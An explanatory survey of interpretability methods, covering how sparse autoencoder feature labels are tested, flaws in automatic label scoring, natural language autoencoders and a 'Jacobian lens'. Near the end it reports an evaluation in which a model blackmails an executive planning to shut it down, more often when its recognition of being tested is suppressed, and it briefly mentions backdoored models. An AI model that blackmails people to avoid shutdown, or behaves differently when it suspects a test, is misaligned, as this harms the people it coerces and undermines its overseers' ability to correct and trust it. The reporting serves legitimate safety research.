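A label such as "Arabic script" is a hypothesis about a feature, and people use such labels to make several different claims. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three, using sentiment as an example. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, a researcher may be able to use it to make the model's writing more positive, or the model may rely on it to judge sentiment. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others, so a thorough test needs several steps. Bricken and colleagues carried out these steps for a handful of features in their one-layer model, and their study of the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, shows the whole procedure.

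### Turning a concept into a formula

The concept must be exact enough for a computer to check. "Arabic" could mean the language or the script. The feature also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so the researchers tested for the script. They then built a proxy of the same kind as the one for Base64:

proxy = log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

Here P(s | concept) is the probability of a stretch of text s in text that fits the concept, and P(s) is its probability in ordinary text. They used a logarithm because a feature adds to the logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, so training should push the feature's strength to follow this quantity. A feature can also depend on earlier tokens, so they scored stretches of different lengths ending at the current token and kept the highest score.

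For DNA sequences, the proxy treats the text as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼, so the string "CAT" has a probability of 1 in 64. If the token "CAT" makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary text, it is over 15,000 times more likely under the DNA model, and the proxy would mistake the word in a capitalised headline for DNA. The researchers therefore scored at least two tokens at a time.

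Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic letters in blocks of their own, which allows a shortcut. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so P(Arabic) is about 0.0013. If every character in s is Arabic, P(Arabic | s) is 1 and the proxy is ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6. If s contains any other character, the researchers set P(Arabic | s) to one in ten billion, and the proxy is about −16. The proxy is therefore close to a yes-or-no test, and it counts even a space or full stop between two Arabic words as not Arabic.

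### Specificity and sensitivity

Arabic script makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature A/1/3450 is active, about 620 times its share of the training data. This percentage is the feature's specificity, which statisticians would call precision. It is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but it means that most of the tokens on which the feature is barely active are not in Arabic script.

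Weak firings matter less for the model's output, since a feature's effect on the logits grows with its activation. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each firing by its strength, most of the total came from Arabic text. They suggest that weak, inconsistent firings may show that a dictionary direction is slightly off from the one they were looking for. Reading only the strongest examples misses these firings, so for their human ratings the researchers divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled passages from every interval.

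Sensitivity measures how often the feature fires when the concept is present. A/1/3450 misses some Arabic text, including five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the") in a random sample. Another feature, A/1/3134, fires on exactly those five. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic letter in two, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the second half, and A/1/3399 fires on the first. Absorption can also cause gaps like these, so a tester should check which other features are active where a feature misses the concept.

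Two further numbers limit what a label can claim. The density of a feature is the share of all tokens on which it fires, and

specificity × density = sensitivity × base rate

because both sides equal the share of tokens on which the feature fires and the concept is present. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ronge and colleagues came across a feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that fires on 96.67% of tokens. Even if one token in a hundred came from such a discussion, and the feature caught them all, its specificity would be about 1%. Nobody needs to read a single passage to reject that label.

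### Effects on the output

An autoencoder's training does not depend on what the model does with an activation, so a feature's effect on the output is independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

The quickest check is to look at the feature's logit weights. For A/1/3450, most tokens have weights near zero, while a small group with much larger positive weights consists of Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them. But logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. They may be too small to matter, the feature may fire only where other features rule those tokens out, or the weights may be a poor approximation because they ignore the model's final rescaling step.

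Ablation directly tests a feature's effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues ran the model up to its MLP layer, used the autoencoder to compute the feature's activation f on every token, subtracted f times the feature's direction d, and ran the rest of the model. This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Without the feature, the model gave lower probabilities to the Arabic tokens that came next and a higher probability to a full stop, which other scripts also use.

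The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the feature, A/1/3450, at the highest value they had observed. The model then generated text that fitted the label. This test shows what a feature can do at an unusual strength, and it complements ablation, which shows what the feature contributes in ordinary text.

The effect of amplifying a feature depends on the strength setting. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" and asked Llama to complete "My favorite sport is". Normally the model wrote about baseball. At a strength setting of 1 it wrote about soccer and basketball, and it discussed tennis only at 2. A tester who tried only a low setting would have concluded that the label was wrong.

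Finally, Bricken and colleagues checked that the feature was not just a single neuron and was not specific to one model. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to its direction, and the neuron that follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The closest feature in their second model, B/1/1334, has a correlation of 0.91 with A/1/3450 and is, if anything, more specific when it activates weakly. The two features' logit weights agree on Arabic tokens but are largely unrelated on all others, which suggests that the small weights on those other tokens are interference from superposition.

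### When the proxy is at fault

A single correlation between feature and proxy combines specificity and sensitivity. If both were simply on or off, and both were rare, the correlation would be close to

√(specificity × sensitivity)

A feature that never fires wrongly but misses three-quarters of the concept's cases would have a correlation of 0.5. The Arabic feature has a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.81, which would imply a sensitivity of about two-thirds. The actual sensitivity may differ because the feature fires with varying strength.

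| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Correlation with closest feature in model B |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The Hebrew feature scores much worse than the other two on the first measure, but it recurs in the second model just as reliably. Part of the gap comes from the proxy, which does not count the spaces and punctuation inside Hebrew text as Hebrew. Part of the gap is real, because the feature does not fire on some Hebrew text. Most Hebrew letters take two bytes and share the same first byte, and a separate feature, A/1/1016, fires on that first byte and predicts the second.

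When a feature and a proxy disagree, reading the passages can show which one is wrong. Bricken and colleagues examined random passages on which only their DNA feature or only the proxy fired. In all but two, the feature correctly indicated DNA that the strict four-letter proxy had missed. One example was "TGG AGT", which contains a space. In another, the feature fired on punctuation just before a sequence began, and ablating it there made the model worse at predicting the sequence. The correlation of 0.8 between the feature and the proxy therefore understates how well the feature fits the concept of DNA.

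The proxy for Base64 gave the lowest score, 0.38, partly because hexadecimal strings also pass it. A second proxy, for hexadecimal, could exclude them. A random hexadecimal character carries four bits and a random Base64 character six, so each character in a string made only of hexadecimal characters is two bits of evidence that the string is hexadecimal. Over 32 characters that adds up to 64 bits, enough to classify the string as hexadecimal. The researchers say they found proxies for hexadecimal and binary strings useful but did not include them in the published analysis.

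Few concepts can be written as a formula, so someone usually has to read the passages to judge whether a feature matches a concept. Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and Base64 because each has a distinctive set of characters. They note that a formula for identifying text about fantasy games would be hard to define.

### Labels written by a language model

Checking features by reading is slow. Bricken and colleagues' human rater scored 162 features and neurons, with a median of 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons. Dictionaries now typically have between 16,000 and 262,000 units, according to *DECODE* (2026), which studies how automatic labelling goes wrong.

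Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the standard solution in 2023. One language model reads passages on which a neuron fires and writes an explanation. A second step, called simulation, gives a model only that explanation and some new text, and asks it to predict the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

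r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A label gets a high score if someone who knows only the label can tell where the neuron fires.

Bricken and colleagues adapted this method for dictionary features. They showed Claude 2 up to 49 passages per feature, including passages that activated the feature weakly, random passages, and passages where its most strongly activating tokens appeared in other contexts. Claude wrote an explanation of the feature, then used it to predict activations on 60 new passages of nine tokens each. The researchers also gave Claude a mix of random tokens and tokens with high logit weights, and asked which ones the feature should make more likely. On this second test, Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

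The choice of test passages affects the score. Most features are inactive on almost all random text, so a label that predicts zero nearly everywhere can score well on random passages. Testing on passages where the feature is known to fire avoids this problem, but it makes the feature look far more common than it is.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less in 2024. In detection, the scoring model reads a passage and the label and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true examples accepted and the share of false examples rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

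*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that these tests use about a fifth of the tokens that simulation does and take a seventeenth of the time. It estimates that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods that used closed models. The tests' scores have a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the tests and simulation often rank labels differently.

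### What a high score is worth

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran an automatic labelling benchmark five times on one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and got nearly the same score each time, with an average of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The scores of two dictionaries would have to differ by at least 0.016 for a single run of each to show which was better. When Chanin compared close variants of one dictionary design, random variation between training runs was larger than the difference between the variants.

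A stable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The passages were 17 tokens long, and software had cut most of them so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth token, which it also marked. In the false examples, the ninth token was almost never marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without seeing the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

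Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code. If the program had placed the marks on the false examples at random, the rule would still have scored about 0.88. OpenAI's original test data has a similar flaw. It lists the five passages with the strongest activation first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five correlates with the true activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

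Chen did not find that the language models had used these clues. In the few examples where the ninth-token rule and the correct answer disagreed, the models mostly answered correctly. In a separate test, one scoring model ranked features in much the same order with and without the clue. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence that a label is accurate if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

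A better test compares predictions made from a feature's own label with predictions made from another feature's label. Chen cut passages at random positions, so the peak activation could fall anywhere, and gave them to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Jev's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when the labels were correct and 0.013 when they were shuffled. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The labels therefore carry information about when features fire, though much less than the stored scores suggest.

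### Two labels for one feature

Feature 5972 in a dictionary for layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, has two labels on Neuronpedia. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "base64 encoding", while OpenAI's o4-mini described long strings of mixed letters and digits used as identifiers, such as codes, hashes and transaction numbers. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file so that people can check whether a copy is intact.

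The rest of the entry doesn't settle the matter. Neuronpedia shows no passages where the feature fires, and the tokens whose scores it raises most include " a", "," and " the". Its density is 0.001%, meaning it fires on about 1,000 of the roughly 100 million tokens in Neuronpedia's sample. If Base64 made up one token in 10,000 there, the feature could fire on at most a tenth of it. In that case, even if the first label is right about the subject, the feature would cover only some kinds of Base64.

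A tester could separate the two labels by writing the same data in different ways:

```
a sentence, in Base64         VGhlIHRyYWluIGxlZnQgYXQgbm9vbg==
the same, in hexadecimal      54686520747261696e206c656674206174206e6f6f6e
a hash, in hexadecimal        d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e
the same, in Base64           1B2M2Y8AsgTpgAmY7PhCfg==
an order number               KX7-20418-QB
```

The sentence is "The train left at noon". The hash is the MD5 hash of an empty file. It is easy to check, but it is so common online that a real test should use hashes of unusual files. Each string would go into a short sentence that makes the string's purpose clear. The table adds a third hypothesis, that the feature responds to anything that looks random.

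| Input | Feature for Base64 | Feature for identifiers | Feature for random-looking strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment, in Base64 | fires | silent | fires |
| Same attachment, in hexadecimal | silent | silent | fires |
| File hash, in hexadecimal | silent | fires | fires |
| Same hash, in Base64 | fires | fires | fires |
| Order number | silent | fires | fires |

The Base64 attachment and the hexadecimal hash are enough to tell the three hypotheses apart, and the other rows test that result further. The tester should also try a sentence that mentions Base64 encoding but contains no Base64 text, in case the feature responds to the topic. The strings should have about the same number of tokens.

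*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) automates this kind of test. Its agent keeps several rival labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then runs them through the model and revises the labels that fail. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic. Twelve texts are enough to reject a bad label but not to confirm a good one very precisely, because a feature that misses 22% of the texts matching its label would still fire on all 12 about one time in twenty.

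*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that also changes the feature's activity in passages that activate it and observes what the model writes. This lets the agent revise its account of what the feature does as well as when it fires. Both approaches still need ordinary text. Written examples can show that feature 5972 responds to hashes, but estimating how many of its roughly 1,000 natural firings are on hashes requires a sample of those firings.

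### Labels that depend on the texts

A label can fit every passage a tester has read and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

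Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, and in 14% of the random sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a randomly chosen direction in activation space. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

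Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along any direction, even a random one, often have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection may not resemble those in another. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

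Some sentences in any collection must rank highest for a BERT neuron, even if the neuron has nothing to do with them. The sparse dictionary features in newer work are less exposed to this problem because they can be inactive on an entire collection. A tester can also compare activation strengths, since the top-ranked passage in one collection may activate the feature only weakly compared with passages in another.

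But collecting examples in one place can still produce labels that are too broad or too narrow. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development. Texts that a model wrote to fit this label did not activate the feature, because it responds to code in the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles.

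### Coffee, coffins and poison

Ronge and colleagues tested the labels of features in dictionaries of Llama 3.1 8B on texts they wrote themselves. Some labels fit their features well. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" also fired on German and Japanese text about coffee. Its activation rose as test sentences became more closely related to coffee, and amplifying it turned a sentence about cocktails into one about coffee. A feature for regret and mourning fired on words such as "grief" and made the model write sadly about summer.

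Like the feature that fires on both coffee and coffins, a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" also fires on the letters "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". The labelling model was presumably shown passages about Morocco and named their subject, because those passages don't show that the first three letters are enough to activate the feature. Testing the feature on one text containing "morsel" would show this.

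Another feature, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A reader who sees only passages about drinks can't tell whether the feature responds to the drink or the phrase, because the two nearly always appear together in ordinary text. Testing the label requires passages that contain one without the other.

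Specific labels can also fail to distinguish between features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, and Ronge and colleagues wrote a set of ten words or phrases to match each label, such as "Urban roast bar" for the one about cafés. The intended feature responded most strongly in only two of the five sets. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, share the label "references to coffee", but they fire differently on the same text and change the model's output in different ways.

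Different features often get the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed a large public set of labels written by human experts and found that 82.1% of the features shared a description with at least one other. The usual scores can't detect this because they measure how well a label predicts one feature's activity, not whether it predicts another's equally well. The paper proposes scoring a label by how well it distinguishes its feature from others. Three Base64 features all labelled "Base64" would score well on detection but badly on this test.

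Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show that failures exist, so their results can't be used to estimate how common failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern when people want to use features for safety.

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

If a labelling method finds meaningful features in a network with random weights, a good score doesn't prove that a trained model has learned anything. Bricken and colleagues ran this check on the copy of their one-layer model with shuffled weights. The human rater preferred the trained model's features. For the shuffled model, Claude's guesses about which tokens a feature makes more likely were right about half the time, no better than chance.

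In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on the larger Pythia models, on copies with random weights, and on a control that replaced every token with fresh random noise. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

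The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the 2023 work, the median score for predicting activations was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, although Heap and colleagues describe that work as having shown that automatic scores can tell a trained one-layer model from a random one. Only the human ratings, which took logit weights into account, and the test on output tokens favoured the trained model. Fuzzing looks only at when a feature fires, so it corresponds to the 2023 test that didn't favour the trained model. The studies still disagree somewhat about small models, where Heap and colleagues found lower scores with random weights. It is hard to say why, because the studies randomised the weights and scored the labels differently.

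Both found the same reason for the high scores. A network with random weights still responds to a given input token consistently, so a dictionary can find features for single tokens. These features are easy to label accurately, for example as "the word span", but the labels don't describe anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models.

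A Base64 feature that fires on thousands of different fragments is better evidence of learning than a feature for one word, because it could not arise as simply. A tester could support this by training a dictionary on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and finding no feature with the same label.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version they fixed every unit's direction at random and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another they fixed the encoder templates, and in a third they let each direction move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these dictionaries had label scores of about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked equally well for editing facts in the model's output. A good label score is therefore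 weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

### Checking a label against the weights

All these labels start from passages, so they reflect anything unusual about those passages. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read features from the weights instead. They compare a feature's encoder template with the model's vector for each input token to find the tokens most likely to switch the feature on. They use its logit weights to find the tokens it makes more likely. This method requires no text and no other language model to write a description.

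In one test, a feature counts as semantic if its ten highest-ranked tokens are spelled similarly, the model gives those tokens similar vectors, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A feature whose top tokens are "freezer", "frozen" and "ice" can pass. Another language model's judgments of whether the tokens belonged together nearly always matched these classifications.

Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2's dictionaries pass, but the share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input test works for many features in the first third of the layers and almost none later. The output test works for almost none at the start and for more than half in the last layer. So the two tests suit different parts of the model, and a feature in the middle layers may fail both.

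To check that the results are meaningful, Liu and Deng set features to zero on passages that strongly activate them. They paired each feature that had passed with one that had failed but was the same size and active at the same place. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than removing the one that had failed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for features that had passed and 0.02 to 0.13 for those that had failed.

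The weights also show effects that a list of tokens cannot. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature changes what the next layer's attention heads attend to, and how strongly those heads attend to the feature itself. A feature could be important for directing attention without having a recognisable link to any word. A label based on example passages would then describe where the feature is active but omit its effect on attention.

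*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to label a feature from its decoder direction alone. The direction is added to the model's activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation. The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with filtered Neuronpedia labels for 52% of ordinary test features and for about 80% of a group that tends to contain the most general features. Versions for the last layers tested did much worse. The training labels came from example passages, so agreement shows that the model can reproduce such labels, possibly including their common mistakes.

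Liu and Deng's spelling test would probably reject a Base64 feature, because the feature raises the scores of thousands of fragments, such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp", that share few letters. The character proxy works better for Base64. A tester can calculate the proxy for every token in the vocabulary and check whether the tokens with the highest logit weights also have the highest proxy scores, as Bricken and colleagues did for their one-layer model. In a deeper model, this check works only near the output, and for earlier layers the tester has to use ablation instead.

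## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

Dozens of dictionary features may be active on a single token, and an autoencoder never rebuilds the activation exactly, so even a full set of accurate labels would leave part of the model's state undescribed. Anthropic published two methods in 2026 that start from the whole activation instead. One trains a model to describe the activation in prose, and the other calculates which words the activation makes the model more likely to use. Words capture 60 to 80% of the variation in activations by the first method and less than 10% by the second. The figures differ so much because they measure different things.

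### Describing an activation in prose

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with text. They made two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z, under 500 tokens long. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and estimates the activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one that produced h. Training the pair lowers

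loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from the activations is 0.5 for h̄ and 0.15 for the estimates, the share is 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would give a share of zero.

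The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words one at a time, and the error can't be backpropagated through those choices. It samples descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained to take an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained the two copies separately, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer was trained to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activation from the summary. This first stage was enough to explain 30 to 40% of the variance. Training the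 two together raised this to between 60 and 80%. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 processors.

The 60 to 80% figure doesn't show that this share of a model's state can be put into words. The reconstructor contains the same early layers as the original model, so if the verbalizer copied out the input, the reconstructor could recompute the activation almost exactly. The copied text would score very well without explaining anything. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they can't reproduce all of it because the training texts are longer.

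The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable text either. In early experiments without the head start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. With the head start and a penalty that also discouraged this drift, the text stayed readable, but its quality still declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered versions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

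The descriptions often make false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

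A false detail in a description can still help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong chronicle still conveys that the passage is about Korean history. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstructor's estimate of the activation more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. The loss rewards descriptions that lead back to the right activation, even if they contain false claims. Readers can easily catch false claims about the input by rereading the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting that way.

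Such claims need to be tested by experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout one description and changed related words to match. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference between them to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model switched to a line that ended in "mouse" or "house", so the description had captured something the model used, although some of the new lines were odd.

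The share of variance a description explains is also a poor guide to how much useful information it contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader could recover known facts from the descriptions, such as user traits implied by the context. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 were the best on four of five tests, yet they explained less variance than those for two smaller models. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

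This method may not work at all for some information. The researchers give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Such a model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the model's activations. The researchers don't know how common such cases are.

### Words the model is ready to say

The logit lens reads every activation as if it came from the last layer, which works badly in early layers because the model's representations change from layer to layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for these changes.

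A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation h for one token t at a middle layer. The outputs are the activations at the end of the model for that token and every later one. The table varies with the text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

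Applying J to an activation, followed by the model's own output step, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J h))

In this formula, norm is the model's final rescaling step and W is the weight matrix that produces the logits. On average, the activation makes the model more likely to use the tokens at the top of the list.

The averaging separates a general tendency from an effect in one context. Suppose pushing an activation in some direction raises the score of "basketball" by 0.4 in half of all passages and has no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.2, so the direction counts towards "basketball". If the push lowered the score by 0.4 in the other half, the average would be zero.

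Because the average includes later tokens, the lens can reveal words that the model isn't about to write. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" near the top in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the matching answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions.

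### How much of the activity is sayable

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction under the lens. There are more tokens than dimensions, so adding and subtracting enough of these directions could rebuild almost any activation, and everything would count as sayable. The researchers avoided this by allowing only a few directions at a time, with no subtraction:

h_sayable = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0 and k at most about 25

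The v's are token directions, and an algorithm picks the combination closest to h. The limit is based on the finding that, in the middle layers, each token direction after about the 25th typically improved the match no more than a random direction did.

The sayable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers recorded activations just before the model answered requests of the form "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average over other concepts. The sayable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in what remained. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another by changing its activations. Changing only the sayable part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared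 with 5% for an equally large change to the rest. The 5% effect vanished when they held the relevant sayable directions at their original values.

In principle, a prose description could leave out everything in a model's internal state that can be put into words and still explain more than 90% of the variance. So a high score for a natural language autoencoder doesn't show that its descriptions cover what matters to the model's answers.

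### What a model can do without it

To see what else depends on the part of the internal state that can be put into words, the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at every token, over a range of middle layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, since removing those would simply stop it from writing them.

| Little or no loss, even with the widest range of layers | Worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
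|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions that need several steps |
| Judging sentiment | Translation |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a Caesar cipher |

The model still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but its score on questions that need several steps fell almost to zero. Its score on arithmetic word problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text. Of these tasks, the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, is the most similar to Base64. If the result carries over, a model would need the part of its internal state that can be put into words to read an encoded message. Recognising that a string is Base64, like judging sentiment, might not require that part.

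The same information can be inside or outside the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

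An earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku traced the number of characters in a line to a curve in activation space. While Sonnet 4.5 was wrapping text at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens. When it was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model uses the line length in both tasks, but it only converts the length into a form it can put into words when the question requires it.

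This also limits what we can conclude from the lens about human concepts. Excluding features that simply push the model towards its next word, at most about 15% of the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary lay close to a few token directions. Many of the others track syntax and layout. One fires on the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another on the loop variable in code that counts down. The model isn't disposed to say anything in particular when these features are active, but a person can describe each of them in a phrase. A feature can therefore be outside the sayable part and still be understandable to people. This may well be true of the feature for lone digits in Base64.

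### Objections to the lens

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, an outside researcher accepts the paper's main claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives some access to it. The researcher is less sure about the memory's finer properties and thinks the lens is an approximation that will miss some concepts and report others that aren't there.

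The clearest source of misses is the vocabulary, because the lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. If a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, there is no token for twenty-two, though the model probably represents it. The lens showed "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Anthropic's researchers tried two extensions:

- For about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that led up to each word and used the activations to calculate a direction for it. This recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" whole, but sometimes jumped ahead to the model's answer and skipped the intermediate steps.
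- They trained a model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to the activation. At one token in a conversation about a painkiller overdose, it produced "this dosage be toxic". The phrases explained 31% of the variance, measured after a rescaling, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those for the prose descriptions.

The reviewer also doubts experiments in which the model writes a long answer after an intervention. In one, Sonnet 4.5 finds material it could use to blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. Removing the directions for such words raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. But the intervention may also have stopped the model from writing that the situation was a test, and what a model has already written affects what it does next.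 The reviewer still expects some real effect.

The reviewer's team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. The experiments on translation and spelling errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or the team made a mistake. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answers worked better than swapping the intermediate steps, so the team could not show that the model used those steps. This may be because pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related.

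The team also found unexpected evidence in Qwen of how much the vocabulary matters. Qwen's tokeniser has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including those for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The lens showed these phrases on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues, lines of verse and gibberish. When the team pushed activations away from these phrases, the model tended to miss jokes. It normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the intervention it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The team picked these examples by hand and calls the finding preliminary. The reviewer suspects that English-language models have a similar state, which the lens can't show because no single English token names it.

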